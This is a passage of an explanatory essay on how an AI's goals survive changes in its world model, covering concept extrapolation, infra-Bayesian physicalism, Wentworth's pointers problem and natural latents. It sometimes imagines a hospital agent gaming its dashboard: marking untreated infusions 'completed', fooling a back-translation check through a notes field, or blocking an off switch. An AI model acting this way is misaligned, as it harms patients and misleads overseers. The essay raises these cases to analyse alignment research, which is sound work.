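The rule that labels don't matter causes a more serious problem. Take a model of one hospital appointment with four states: the patient needs it or doesn't, and it is booked or cancelled. The agent sees only whether it is booked, and cancelling it doesn't change whether the patient needs it. Suppose the new model is identical to the old one. Matching every state to itself gives a perfect total of zero, but so does swapping "needed" with "not needed", because everything the agent can see or do stays the same. The swap turns a goal of cancelling only unneeded appointments into a goal of cancelling only needed ones. A person would use the labels to choose between the two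 maps, but the method ignores labels, so it has no grounds for preferring either. Much of what people value also depends on latent variables that no sensor reports.

### Rebinding as a value judgement

Most people accept the same answer for the corridor, but for some other translations, people who know all the facts could still disagree. Once the diamond maximiser knows about neutrons, it can distinguish ordinary carbon from carbon-14, which has two more of them. Carbon-14 atoms form the same chemical bonds, but they are heavier and radioactive, and slowly turn into nitrogen. That would matter to someone who wanted diamonds to last for a million years, but not to someone who wanted them for drill bits. The old goal couldn't include a preference between the two kinds of carbon because its ontology had no neutrons. Whoever rebinds "carbon" has to add that preference.

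Arbital compares this to asking whether a chimpanzee is a person, meaning something people should care about a great deal. Chimpanzees have brains much like ours, but their frontal cortexes are smaller and they lack recursive language. Everyone could agree on these facts and still not know how much a chimpanzee matters, because "person" originally applied to whole human minds. Anyone who redefines the word in terms of brain regions and abilities also decides whether a chimpanzee counts as a person, perhaps without noticing.

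Such cases can matter even if they are rare, because an agent that maximises something will look for the easiest way to meet the definition, and that may well lie at the definition's edge. Arbital aims to separate the formal problem, such as how to rebind "carbon" in a world with only one kind of carbon, from the judgement about edge cases. This seems worth attempting, though the formal part would still need a way to detect edge cases.

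De Blanc proposed studying how people handle such changes, and Wei Dai (2012), in *Ontological Crisis in Humans*, suggests that people mostly don't handle them. Dai imagines a robot that collects spare change around a house and whose utility function takes a list of everyday objects as input. When a prankster upgrades the robot's world model to particle physics, the function gets an input it can't process, and the robot crashes. Human values also seem to take everyday things as inputs: oneself, other people and "dumb matter". In this everyday model, somebody's pain is like a tag attached to a person, but a model based on physics has no such tags.

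People can still pursue what they value after they learn physics. Dai's explanation is that they keep their everyday model, leave their values attached to it, and consult physics only when it helps them predict something, so they never have to decide which movements of particles constitute pain. An agent whose model of the world has several levels could do much the same. Dai doubts this will keep working if people someday copy themselves or merge into group minds, and suspects there may be no translation principled enough to satisfy those who dislike moral arbitrariness.

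Dai doesn't count every major change of belief as an ontological crisis. LessWrong's *Ontological crisis* gives the example of a believer who loses faith in God, but Dai replies that a world without gods has the same ontology as before, with the number of gods set to zero. Some readers of Dai's post saw no crisis. One had no difficulty eating apples after learning that they are made of atoms. Another argued that people's preferences were about the real world all along, since the world determines what appears in their mental maps, and that physics only helps them interpret those preferences. This argument works for apples but helps less with a chimpanzee, where the mental map contains no clear verdict to interpret.

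### Asking the programmers

If the agent is unsure how to reinterpret its goal, it could ask its builders. They could tell it whether carbon-14 counts, so nobody would have to write a formula that covers the case in advance.

Arbital's objection is that the agent needs some definition of "programmers", which can fail in the same way as "carbon". If the agent's old model represented programmers as made of atoms and its new model contains only quantum fields, it may not find any programmers to ask. Tying the definition to a particular webcam or message channel avoids this, but then the agent has a reason to control the channel, and the programmers can't replace that channel.

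An unsigned comment beneath the article disputes this, arguing that no serious proposal picks out the programmers by hand in a fixed ontology. The commenter says an agent would learn what a programmer is from what it perceives, and could reuse the same mechanism when its model of physics changed. The commenter thinks diamond maximisation is a misleading example because it is simple enough to tempt people into writing the goal out by hand, which everyone agrees is hopeless for real values. The comment also says that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), when pressed, fell back on a subtler justification that nobody had published, but it grants that there is some real problem in getting an agent to care about the world.

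The comment seems right that a change in an agent's model of physics is unlikely to make it lose track of its programmers. The hospital's agent can find a nurse without any theory of matter. But it has to notice that there is something to ask, and on Monday it saw only two ordinary rows. It also has to phrase the question so the nurse understands it, which is harder when the agent and the nurse describe the world with different variables. And sometimes, as with the chimpanzee, the people it asks won't have made up their minds.

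### Concept extrapolation

Stuart Armstrong, a former researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, tried to reduce how much an agent has to ask. *Concept Extrapolation*, a primer he co-wrote (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023), starts from the view that human concepts, outside mathematics, are collections of features that usually go together. Doctors once defined death as the heart stopping, which worked because permanent unresponsiveness and brain decay always followed. Advances in heart surgery meant that they no longer always did, so a police AI with the old definition would arrest transplant surgeons. Armstrong calls this kind of breakdown *model splintering*. *Concept extrapolation* means extending the concept to the new situation while preserving as much of its meaning as possible.

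When a model of the world changes, a concept from the old model may have one obvious successor or several. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), a podcast interview by Daniel Filan, Armstrong gives the example of temperature, which has two successors, the physicist's derivative of energy with respect to entropy and how hot something feels. He expects a unique successor when the everyday concept approximated a simple underlying one, as often happens in physics, but he doesn't think human values are like that.

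The agent's new observations can show which successors to its original goal are worth considering. Armstrong describes images of two stacked digits, in which a zero above a zero is labelled "zero" and a one above a one is labelled "one". A classifier could rely on the top digit, the bottom digit or any single curve. If it later sees unlabelled images with a zero above a one, it learns that the two digits can differ and that it needs to find out which one determines the label. It doesn't need to ask about the hundreds of other features that still occur together.

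Armstrong, in *"Generalised" models*, offers a formalism for such changes. A model consists of a set of features, a set of possible environments and a probability distribution *Q*. A relation *r* links the environments of the old model to those of the new one, for example the pressure and temperature of a gas to the arrangements of atoms that would produce them. The link is sound if no set of environments is more probable than the set it is linked to, in either direction:

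*Q*₀(*E*₀) ≤ *Q*₁(*r*(*E*₀)) and *Q*₁(*E*₁) ≤ *Q*₀(*r*⁻¹(*E*₁))

This formalism describes a change of model, whereas de Blanc's method computes a translation between the old model and the new one. One weakness Armstrong lists is that the formalism doesn't properly cover cases where a model keeps its features but gets better probabilities. Armstrong also told AXRP that the formalism is so general that toy examples where extrapolation succeeds are as easy to construct as ones where it fails. He therefore thought its prospects would mainly have to be settled by experiment.

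The main experiment used CoinRun, a platform game in which an agent earns a reward for reaching a coin. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained an ordinary agent on 100,000 levels that all had the coin at the right-hand end, then tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin in random places. It got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline that just kept moving right and sometimes jumped. The trained agent had learned to go right, and would jump against the end wall forever, even with the coin in view behind the agent.

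The paper's own agent, ACE, first explored 50 of the new levels without reward and compared what it saw with its training data. It produced two candidate goals, corresponding to reaching the right-hand end and getting the coin. A person looked at one typical image for each and picked the coin. ACE then trained for 100,000 more steps, using its own estimate of this goal as the reward, and got the coin in 71.70% of levels. A "prudent" version, which maximised the average of the two candidate goals without asking a person, got it in 65.42%.

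It is impressive that a single choice between two pictures could correct the goal. But the agent learned from that choice which reward was right, which seems to conflict with the abstract's claim that ACE uses no new reward information. ACE also practised on the new kind of level and the ordinary agent did not, so some of the gain may have come from practice. The algorithm is also proprietary, so outsiders can't examine why it produced those two candidates, which is the step that matters most for harder concepts.

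Filan's objections on AXRP concern cases where the candidate extrapolations conflict. The Bitcoin blockchain grows longer nearly every day, so the world is always new in some respect. "I want a high bank balance" could be extrapolated to hold forever, or to reverse when the blockchain reaches a certain length. After that point the two candidates are exact opposites, and averaging them is useless. Armstrong answers that the agent should ignore such reversals unless the person's behaviour hints at them, and concedes that averaging was only a placeholder for a better method. Filan also asks how an agent could tell an irrelevant novelty, like a longer blockchain, from a crucial one, like everybody losing consciousness. Armstrong says that people find the difference obvious, but an agent that already had this human judgement would need much less help with extrapolation.

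Armstrong co-founded a company in February 2022 to pursue the idea, according to *Aligned AI* on the EA Forum. Concept extrapolation no longer seems to be a separate line of research. Shallow Review, a 2025 survey of AI safety research agendas, doesn't list it among its theoretical agendas, and lists Armstrong under work on guiding models during pretraining, with two papers.

### Placing value on computations

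In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel reject translation altogether. They consider giving each hypothesis about physics its own map to the ontology in which the agent's values are defined, much as de Blanc's method would, but object that such maps make absurd hypotheses look simple. In the language of quantum fields, "all the paperclips are red" takes a very long description. But if a hypothesis already contains a map that picks out paperclips, a short addition can specify that the laws of physics will change when they are all red. A hostile intelligence could also exploit the maps by simulating the agent's surroundings so that the hypothesis that the agent is in the simulation has the simpler map.

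One alternative is to value the computations that the physical world carries out. Hypotheses may differ on whether the world consists of atoms or fields, but for each of them one can ask which programs the world runs. A utility function that refers to those programs needs no translation when the model of physics changes.

*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (Ogren, 2025) defines what it means for the world to run a program. Let Γ be a set of possible answer sheets, each giving a result for every program under consideration. Some sheets give 63 for 7 × 9, and others give a wrong answer. Let α be the subset of Γ that is compatible with everything in the physical world. If every sheet in α gives 63, then something in the world depends on that answer, perhaps a calculator or a grid of seven rows of nine objects, and the computation counts as running. If the sheets in α disagree, nothing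 in the world determines the answer. A mathematical operation called the bridge transform converts joint beliefs about physics and computations into beliefs about which computations run. The agent's losses depend only on α and on which answer sheet is correct, so they can be defined without reference to a physical ontology.

The agent's beliefs are "infra-Bayesian", meaning it has a set of probability distributions instead of one and picks the action whose worst expected loss across the set is smallest. Kosoy explains in AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022) that the theory is meant for agents that can't assume the real environment is among their hypotheses. AIXI-atomic was such an agent, but it had no way to allow for the real environment being missing from its hypotheses.

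Kosoy and Appel say that for a diamond maximiser, the relevant computations are simulations of the physics used to define diamonds. This seems to leave part of the old problem in place. If the programmers of 1900 wrote a simulation of classical atoms, it isn't clear that a quantum universe would count as running it. The approach also appears to make a simulated diamond as good as a real one, since it matters only that the computation runs, not what it runs on. Some people would accept this for minds, but the hospital would not accept a simulated infusion for patient 208.

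The original version's bridge transform always allowed for the possibility that every computation was already running. An agent that plans for the worst case must then assume that any computation it considers bad, such as one that amounts to somebody suffering, is running whatever the agent does. It therefore has no reason to try to prevent suffering and can only act to bring about good things. Kosoy and Appel acknowledged that the framework put odd constraints on the utility function. Ogren calls this the biggest limitation of the original and offers a new bridge transform to remove it. Roughly, the new transform starts from the possibilities in which as few computations run as the agent's beliefs allow, so preventing one can again make sense.

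Unlike concept extrapolation, this work still belongs to a recognised theoretical programme. Shallow Review lists six papers under Kosoy's "learning-theoretic agenda", whose aims include translating between an AI's ontology and ours. But the theory is far from any agent that a hospital could run. Kosoy and Appel work with finite sets of programs and physical states, and assume that the agent can access its own source code. They prove basic properties of the mathematics but do not yet show how quickly such an agent could learn.

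## Valuing things that nobody observes directly

De Blanc's corridor agent translated a goal between two of its own models and could inspect both. When a person gives an agent a task, one of the models is in the person's head, where the agent can't inspect it, and the goal may concern things that neither the person nor the agent can see.

Suppose the hospital's manager wants patients to get their infusions on time but never visits the ward. Each morning the manager checks a dashboard that counts the infusions still marked "booked" after their slot has passed. The manager cares about the patients but sees only the count. The alignment researcher John Wentworth thinks people are in this position with most of what they value. In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), Wentworth describes this as the main conceptual barrier to aligning AI.

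### Wentworth's argument

The argument has four premises.

1. People value the actual state of things, not their own estimate of it.
2. What they value are latent variables in their own models of the world, such as whether somebody is happy.
3. These variables need not correspond to anything in the physical world, or to any variable in an AI's model.
4. People's models of the world may predict badly.

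If the AI plans with the person's model, it may predict badly and so choose badly, but a better model of its own may not contain the things the person values.

Wentworth supports the first premise with the example of someone who pays to have their name etched on a plaque and launched out of the solar system. If a technician removes the plaque just before launch, the customer will never find out, but they still won't have got what they wanted.

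To make the problem precise, Wentworth treats the person as an ideal reasoner with a causal model of the world. An AI that helps this person should choose the action *a* that maximises

E[*u*(*X*) | do(*A* = *a*)]

*X* stands for all the variables in the person's model, whether or not anyone observes them, and *u* is the person's utility function. *A* is the variable in that model that represents what the AI does. do(*A* = *a*) means setting *A* to *a* in the model and computing the effects, without treating the action as evidence about its causes. E is an average over everything the person is unsure about, weighted by the person's own probabilities. It has to use those probabilities because *u* takes *X* as input, and *X* exists only in the person's model.

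To people, these variables seem to be real things in the world rather than parts of a model, so Wentworth compares them to pointers, which in programming are values that refer to something stored elsewhere. The pointers problem is to find out what, if anything, the variables refer to.

### Ranking pictures and ranking actions

An AI might try to learn what people value by showing them pictures of possible worlds and asking which they prefer. In Wentworth's example, a genocide is taking place in one world, but the pictures don't show it, so people rank that world as highly as a peaceful one. The pictures of a few other worlds include news reports of mass graves, and people rank those worlds low. The AI may conclude that people want mass killings kept out of the news.

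The hospital manager could make the same mistake with a dashboard. Suppose ten patients a week get their infusions late, and the agent is considering two plans.

| Plan | Patients treated late | Count on the dashboard |
|---|---|---|
| Stop cancelling blood tests that infusions depend on | 4 | 4 |
| Mark most of the overdue infusions "completed" | 10 | 2 |

A manager who compares the two dashboards will choose the second plan.

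Having the manager rank the plans directly solves the problem for these two plans, but Wentworth gives three reasons why it fails in general. People can't work out all the effects of an AI's actions, and their models of the world may be too inaccurate to predict those effects even with unlimited time. Their models may also not include the actions at all, just as premodern thinkers' models didn't include genetic engineering. In practice, the manager would be looking at several thousand calls to `set_status`, and might falsely believe that only nurses can mark an infusion "completed".

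### What choices can't reveal

The AI could instead infer the manager's values from what the manager does. But people also care about strangers whom their choices will never affect. Suppose a person's utility is a sum, *f*₁(*X*₁) + *f*₂(*X*₂) + *f*₃(*X*₃) + …, with one term for each thing they care about. If a decision changes only *X*₃, the other terms are the same for every option, so the person can ignore them. This is how people can make decisions without evaluating the whole world. But if a person's decisions never affect *X*₁, the AI can't learn anything about *f*₁ from them.

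Even when a choice does affect something hidden, it doesn't show that the person values the hidden thing. Let *o* be everything the manager observes and *a* what the manager does, and define

*u*′(*o*, *a*) = E[*u*(*X*) | *o*, *a*]

A manager with the utility function *u*′ cares only about a quantity computed from observations and actions, but makes the same choices as a manager who cares about patients. Vanessa Kosoy describes a similar substitution in *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* (2019). An AI that learned *u*′ could predict the manager perfectly, but it would have learned a goal about what the manager sees, and it could change the dashboard in ways the manager never considered.

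Abram Demski, then a researcher at MIRI, adds in *Policy Alignment* (2018) that observing someone's choices isn't enough to fully separate their values from their beliefs either. Someone who ignores the possibility that love isn't real may think it very unlikely, or may not care what happens if love isn't real. Both descriptions fit all the same decisions.

### Values that an audit could check

Kosoy distinguishes values that some experiment could check from values that none could. Alice, who lives in Dominica, gives money to prevent malaria in Africa and never sees the result, but somebody could go and check. If Alice instead valued the condition of a Flying Spaghetti Monster whose existence made no observable difference, no agent could learn how to serve her. Kosoy excludes such cases by defining rewards only over states that an agent could in principle tell apart by acting and observing.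 Under some mathematical conditions, she proves that an experiment that gives an unbiased estimate of the reward always exists.

Running the experiment may make the outcome worse. Kosoy imagines an agent making paperclips inside a closed box. It can open a shutter to look, but this makes the machinery move chaotically and ruins the work. The hospital could similarly find out about late infusions by having nurses ring every patient, but the nurses would then have less time for infusions. *Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) also studies agents that can't always observe their rewards, for example because they have to ask a human.

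This makes the manager's problem look easier to handle than the genocide example suggests. The dashboard doesn't show whether patient 208 got an infusion on Tuesday, but an auditor can find out. So engineers can give the agent a goal about infusions and pay for occasional checks, instead of rewarding it for a low count.

### Ghosts and depression

Wentworth considers a person who wants ghosts to be happy, and asks what an AI should do for this person if ghosts don't exist. An audit would not help them. Several commenters didn't find the question difficult, and one of them suggested that the AI could do whatever would please ghosts if they were real.

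Demski gave a harder version of the example, in which a community justifies honesty, hard work and not murdering relatives by the need to keep its ancestors' ghosts happy. If its members learned that there were no ghosts, they would eventually find something else to believe. But they don't trust in advance that they would react well, so an AI can't just predict their reaction and treat it as what they really value. Another commenter answered that most of a person's values don't depend on any one belief like this, and that someone who stops believing in ghosts will still protect their family. That seems right about most people, but it leaves open what to do about the values that do depend on the belief.

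Demski's other example, depression, is closer to a hospital's work. People talk about depression as a hidden condition that produces symptoms such as low mood and poor sleep. According to Demski, many psychologists think the symptoms reinforce one another and no hidden condition causes them. An AI with the second view might treat the symptoms more effectively, but its model would have no "depression" variable to reduce. It shouldn't respond by persuading patients that they are cured, and going back to the cruder model of a hidden condition would make it worse at treating them.

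Demski suggests that the AI use whatever model the patient has reason to think tracks depression well. People already trust a good psychiatrist's judgement of how depressed they are over their own. But the patient has to expect the AI's estimate to match the truth. Matching the patient's own estimate isn't enough, because the AI could achieve that by deceiving the patient.

### Whose beliefs the AI should use

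Demski prefers an AI that maximises the formula above, which uses people's own beliefs, and calls this policy alignment. Many people would instead let the AI combine human values with its own superior beliefs. Suppose an AI is confident that a plan will do people a lot of good, while they are confident that it will do harm, and there is no time to find out who is right. The AI will carry out the plan if it maximises their utility according to its own beliefs, but not if it uses theirs.

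A commenter on *Policy Alignment* objected that an AI should buy a lottery ticket when it knows the winning numbers, even if its owner thinks lottery tickets are a waste of money. Demski replied that an owner who believes the AI is reliable about lotteries will approve of its buying tickets when it is confident, but an owner who has reason to think it unreliable shouldn't want it to buy any.

This answers half of Wentworth's dilemma well. An AI that uses a person's beliefs can still predict well, because those beliefs can include the belief that the AI predicts better than the person does. But the AI has to know when the person would trust it, which is difficult if no human could follow the evidence. Demski also acknowledges this difficulty.

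In a review of *The Pointers Problem*, Kosoy questions whether people have a fixed model that could be wrong. People learn, so Kosoy thinks it is better to treat them as starting with many hypotheses, and their values must then be defined under every hypothesis. Kosoy proposes a rough model of the world with a set of states and a reward *r* for each. Every detailed hypothesis comes with a map ι from its own states to the rough ones, so the value of a detailed state *s* is *r*(ι(*s*)). The rough model never changes, but it leaves enough unspecified to fit many possible worlds.

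An AI that starts with the same beliefs as its user could still do better than the user, because it has different sensors and actions. Kosoy counts access to a computer among these, since it lets the AI consider more hypotheses. But these maps seem open to an objection that Kosoy and Appel made to translation maps in general, which is that they can make absurd hypotheses look simple. Kosoy also leaves open what happens when no observation can distinguish two hypotheses, as with the swap between needed and unneeded appointments.

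### Knowing what people mean

The third premise, that an AI may lack the variables people care about, looks weaker now than it did in 2020, because today's language models can discuss late infusions. One commenter argued at the time that an advanced AI would understand English very well, so people could find the right variable in its model by describing what they want.

Wentworth replied that it isn't enough for the AI to have the concept, because somebody still has to connect the AI's training to it. Suppose engineers train an AI to maximise how often a person presses a button, and the person promises to press it in return for a design for a fusion power generator. The AI may know exactly what the person means and still supply a design with side effects that the person won't notice until after pressing the button.

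The commenter considered this a problem of motivation. An alien could learn through conversation to understand human happiness perfectly and still not care about it. The distinction is fair, and it matches the earlier one between failed translation and a wrong motive. But Wentworth is also right that the engineers have to specify something. If they score the hospital's agent by the dashboard, the agent's understanding of "late" makes little difference.

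### Alignment as translation

Wentworth had described the problem more broadly a few months earlier, in *Alignment as Translation* (2020). He begins by asking what would still limit people if computing power and information became almost free. Software could then model the world in microscopic detail and answer any question about it, but people would still need a way to tell it what they want. For example, nothing in a model of air pressure connects the sound of the word "cat" to the cells that make up a cat.

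Wentworth compares the task to getting English translated into Korean. Programmers now translate by hand, which is slow and error-prone. They could give examples instead, but that would be like pointing at trees and saying "tree" to a Korean speaker who doesn't know this is a language lesson. They could also offer rewards, but then somebody would have to check the translations.

One way to check is to have a second group translate the Korean back into English, and to reward both groups if the result matches the original. A commenter imagined doing this with two AIs, one that carries out instructions and another that reports what the first did, and saw that they could cheat if the first wrote the instructions down somewhere for the second to read out. In the hospital, the first AI could type "all infusions on time" into a notes field.

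The remaining option is to let the AI do the translating. People would then still have to convey one instruction themselves, but only one, something like "please learn this language". If they get that instruction wrong, the rest will be wrong too.

Another commenter expected AIs to use models with several levels, as people do. Wentworth agreed that they often will, but said this helps only if their levels resemble ours. In later work on natural latents, Wentworth tries to establish when an AI's levels will resemble ours.

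### Slow and reversible actions

Rohin Shah, who wrote the weekly Alignment Newsletter, liked this picture but wasn't sure that translation is the central problem. If bad translations were the main danger, Shah would address it with an undo button and an off switch. These may not be enough against an AI that is optimising for something, because it might prevent people from using them.

Wentworth answered that an AI can be dangerous without pursuing a goal if it can make large, irreversible changes faster than anyone can stop it and surprises its users about as often as the AI of 2020 did.

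Shah argued that slow and reversible action would eliminate about 95% of the problems without anyone having to solve translation in general. An AI asked to cure cancer might still come up with a plan that kills everyone, but people would have time to stop it. They could start with simple tasks that they can check quickly, then let the AI work faster as they gained confidence in it. Shah expected this to reduce competitiveness somewhat, but not too much. Railway's 48-hour delay on deletions is a small working example.

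Wentworth objects that "slow" means slow enough for a person to double-check, which makes many uses of AI too expensive, and that the person may not understand what they are checking. Wentworth also argues that if millions of rounds of training haven't produced a correct translation, a few more after deployment probably won't.

Wentworth also argues that "reversible" needs translating. In the hospital's database, the agent can reverse a cancellation by calling `set_status(4417, "booked")`, which returns the table to its earlier state. On Monday, before anybody has told the patient, this undoes the cancellation for the patient too. By Tuesday afternoon, the call still restores the row, but the patient has already missed the blood test. A program that classifies an action as reversible whenever it can restore the table will wrongly classify the cancellation as reversible even then.

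Shah accepts that an undo button has a translation problem, but thinks that problem may be easier than the general one. This is plausible here because the hospital would need to know when a cancellation becomes final for a patient, but not what every appointment is for. It could hold each cancellation for a day to give the patient time to object, though some patients won't read their messages.

### Whether a partial translation can improve itself

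Shah hoped that people could use an AI that is 95% safe to design one that is 99% safe, and continue from there. Wentworth replied with another example from Korean. Suppose somebody with a dictionary that is 95% accurate wants a Korean-speaking friend's help with the rest. They have to ask the right question, and "What would you say if you wanted to convey this?" is easy to confuse with "What should I say if I want to convey this?" The two questions would usually get similar answers, so the mistake could go unnoticed until it mattered. They can't find the dictionary's errors with the dictionary alone, so they need another source of information about what is correct.

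Shah answered that people get this information by trying things and seeing whether the AI does what they want. If it doesn't, they can unplug it and start again. Wentworth thought this would miss rare failures and ones that don't look like failures.

Both could be right. Suppose the hospital's agent cancels 1,000 appointments a month, 50 of them by mistake. Forty of the affected patients ring to complain, and the engineers fix whatever caused those errors. The agent is now right 99% of the time, as Shah hoped. But the other ten patients didn't complain, because they were too ill to ring or didn't know what the appointment was for. Engineers who rely on complaints will never find these cases. A nurse who rang 100 patients at random after their cancellations would find one of these mistakes on average.

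The two also disagree about how much the last few percent matter. Wentworth thinks eliminating 95% of the problems may produce less than 10% of the value. *Value of the Long Tail* draws on Wentworth's experience trying to automate mortgages. One applicant had a roof repair in progress, and another had an ex-spouse on the title. Each oddity was rare, but most loans had at least one, and most of the benefit of automation disappeared once a human had to step in. For example, if 50 possible oddities each independently affect 3% of loans, about 78% of loans will have at least one.

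In *What's Hard About Long Tails?* (2020), Wentworth argues that fixing problems as they come up can't deal with a large number of rare cases. If a self-driving car has 100 subsystems and any six can interact to cause a failure, Wentworth counts a trillion possible failures. (Counting each set of six only once gives about 1.2 billion, which is still too many to fix one at a time.) Fixing the common problems can make matters worse by removing the warnings. A commenter replied that the number of possible failures doesn't show that they are likely, and that real cars fail in simpler ways, such as mistaking a woman holding a bicycle for a woman riding one.

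Shah pointed out that large technology companies do well with software that is full of bugs. Wentworth agreed, but said that those bugs rarely kill anyone. Some bugs also do damage that can't be undone. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital accidentally connected the real stock market to a program that generated random test orders. The firm was ruined by the time it fixed the problem, about 45 minutes later.

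Shah was somewhat persuaded that testing and reversibility wouldn't be enough even if alignment were only a matter of translation, and he expected AI systems to make dumb mistakes, perhaps including fatal ones. But he thought it very hard to cause an existential catastrophe by mistake. In his view, an AI would have to be trying to cause one and be very good at generalising to new situations. Such an AI should also be good at handling rare cases, including rare cases of what people want.

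Wentworth replied that predicting the world well doesn't guarantee understanding what people want, since even a perfect model of every particle would still need to be translated into the things people value. But he saw at least a 20% chance that AI turns out aligned by default, and Shah agreed that nobody could be confident that it would.

Wentworth and Shah came closest to agreement on what the first instruction should be. Wentworth suggested telling the AI to treat its instructions as evidence of what people want rather than take them literally, which might let it recover from errors in the instructions. Shah proposed "help me get what I want". He felt this should be easier to translate than most things, but couldn't say why.

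## When two models' concepts can be translated into each other

A model can predict the world well without representing it as people do. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine popularised the point that two models can make the same testable predictions and still have completely different internal structures. A nurse might predict tomorrow's records by thinking about which patients are well enough for treatment, while a neural network predicts them from thousands of numbers with no obvious meaning. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) worked out when a latent variable in one model is guaranteed to be a function of the latent variables in another.

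They assume that both models give the same probabilities for two observable things, *X*₁ and *X*₂, such as two records about one patient. The models may disagree about everything else.

### Mediation and redundancy

A latent variable Λ *mediates* between *X*₁ and *X*₂ if the two are independent given Λ:

P(*X*₁, *X*₂ | Λ) = P(*X*₁ | Λ) · P(*X*₂ | Λ)

Λ then accounts for all the information the two share. For example, the first hundred rolls of a loaded die help predict the next hundred, but they don't help someone who already knows how the die is loaded.

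A latent variable Λ′ is *redundant* if either observable is enough to work it out, so that there are functions *f*₁ and *f*₂ with

Λ′ = *f*₁(*X*₁) = *f*₂(*X*₂)

Wentworth and Lorell's example is the colour of a bike, which is visible in any small patch of a photograph of it.

A *natural latent* has both properties. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is very nearly a natural latent. A thermometer gives the same reading in every part of the container, and someone who knows the temperature can learn almost nothing more about the motions of the molecules in one part by observing those in a distant part.

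### Why a mediator determines a redundant latent

If the agent's model contains a mediator Λ and the nurse's model contains a redundant latent Λ′, then Λ′ is a function of Λ. The proof is short when there are two observables.

1. Fix a value λ of the agent's latent. Given λ, *X*₁ and *X*₂ are independent, so *f*₁(*X*₁) and *f*₂(*X*₂) are independent too.
2. Let *p* be the probability, given λ, that Λ′ has some value *v*. Both *f*₁(*X*₁) and *f*₂(*X*₂) equal Λ′, so each has probability *p* of being *v*. Because they are independent, the probability that both are *v* is *p*².
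3. But they always have the same value, so the probability that both are *v* is also *p*. Therefore *p* = *p*², and *p* is either 0 or 1.
4. So Λ′ has only one possible value for each λ, which makes it a function of Λ.

The theorem extends to any number of observables. If they are all independent given Λ, and each of them determines Λ′, then Λ determines Λ′. A natural latent is therefore the smallest mediator, since every other mediator contains all its information. It is also the largest redundant latent. If both models have a natural latent over the same observables, each model's latent can be computed from the other's.

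Wentworth and Lorell also prove a converse. Suppose the nurse's latent is a mediator, and the nurse wants a guarantee that it is a function of the agent's latent, whichever mediator the agent happens to use. The agent could use *X*₁ itself, which mediates trivially because nothing about *X*₁ then remains to be correlated with *X*₂. It could equally use *X*₂. The nurse's latent must therefore be a function of each observable, which is the definition of redundancy. So among mediators, only natural latents come with this guarantee. (The nurse's latent has to be a mediator to begin with. Otherwise a constant would qualify, since it is a function of anything.)

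Real records contain mistakes, so an approximate version matters more in practice. The conditional entropy *H*(Λ′ | *X*₁) is the average uncertainty about Λ′, in bits, that remains after seeing *X*₁. It is 0 if *X*₁ settles the matter, and 1 if Λ′ is still like a fair coin toss. Call this ε₁, and call the corresponding figure for *X*₂ ε₂. Let ε_med be the information that *X*₁ and *X*₂ still share given Λ. Then

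*H*(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ ε_med + ε₁ + ε₂

This follows from splitting the uncertainty about Λ′ given Λ into the part that would remain after learning *X*₁ and the part that learning *X*₁ would remove. The first part is at most ε₁. The second is information about Λ′ that *X*₁ contains and Λ doesn't. Any of this information that *X*₂ also contains counts towards ε_med, and the rest counts towards ε₂.

Wentworth and Lorell use one figure, ε_red, for both redundancy errors, so their bound is ε_med + 2ε_red. In their example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and then another 1,000 times. The bias mediates between the two batches. Whether the first batch was mostly heads is approximately redundant, because the second batch nearly always has the same majority. The second batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's majority, nearly all of it from coins that are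 close to fair. The theorem then implies that the bias determines the first batch's majority to within 0.12 bits. Counting the two redundancy errors separately lowers this to 0.058 bits, because the first batch determines its own majority exactly.

### An infusion with two records

Suppose a patient's infusion is equally likely to go ahead or not. The pharmacy records whether it did, and so does the desk that arranges transport home. Each record is wrong 1% of the time, independently of the other. The uncertainty that either record leaves is

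−0.01 log₂ 0.01 − 0.99 log₂ 0.99 ≈ 0.081 bits

The errors are independent, so the records are independent given whether the infusion went ahead, and ε_med is 0. The total is about 0.16 bits. If a latent in the agent's model mediates between the two records, knowing it leaves at most about that much uncertainty about whether the infusion went ahead, even if nobody taught the agent the word "infusion". For a yes-or-no fact, the best guess has a probability of error of at most half the entropy in bits, so somebody who could read the agent's latent could guess with an error rate of at most about 8%.

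If the transport desk stops keeping records and its column always reads "unknown", mediation still holds, because a column that never changes is independent of everything. Redundancy fails, because the column leaves one bit of uncertainty about the infusion. The bound rises to 1.08 bits, which is more than the one bit a yes-or-no fact can contain, so it no longer guarantees anything. The agent may not need a concept of infusions, because there is no correlation between the two columns for that concept to explain.

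The original example has a less obvious problem. What the pharmacy typed is also a variable, and it also satisfies both conditions approximately.

| Latent variable | Left by the pharmacy's record | Left by the desk's record | ε_med | Total (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the infusion went ahead | 0.081 | 0.081 | 0 | 0.162 |
| What the pharmacy typed | 0 | 0.140 | 0 | 0.140 |

By this measure, the pharmacy's entry is a slightly more natural concept than the infusion. The two differ in only 1% of cases, but in those cases a patient goes untreated while the pharmacy has recorded the treatment as given. If the transport desk copied the pharmacy's entries, the entry would be a perfect natural latent and the infusion would be only an approximate one. So the staff could find a variable in the agent's model that translates almost perfectly into "the infusion went ahead" but actually represents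 the pharmacy's entry.

A commenter on *Why Care About Natural Latents?*, an informal introduction to the theory, had a related worry. Caring only about latents that make two observations independent reminded them of deception and of "wireheading", in which an agent tampers with the signal it is supposed to maximise.

### What the two models must agree on

*Why Care About Natural Latents?* describes two reasoners whose odds are roughly the same whenever they try to set up a bet, but the theorem requires the odds to be identical. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) discusses this weakness, and an example is easy to construct.

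Suppose two departments each hold a file of 1,000 random bits. The agent's model treats the files as unrelated, so it has no latent connecting them. The nurse's model assigns a 1% chance that one file is a copy of the other, and has a latent that holds the copied contents if there is a copy. This latent is natural to within about 0.16 bits. The two models' probabilities for anything in the files differ by at most one percentage point, but the nurse's latent contains about 10 bits of information on average, none of which is in the agent's model. If the two models had assigned exactly the same probabilities, at most 0.16 bits could have been missing.

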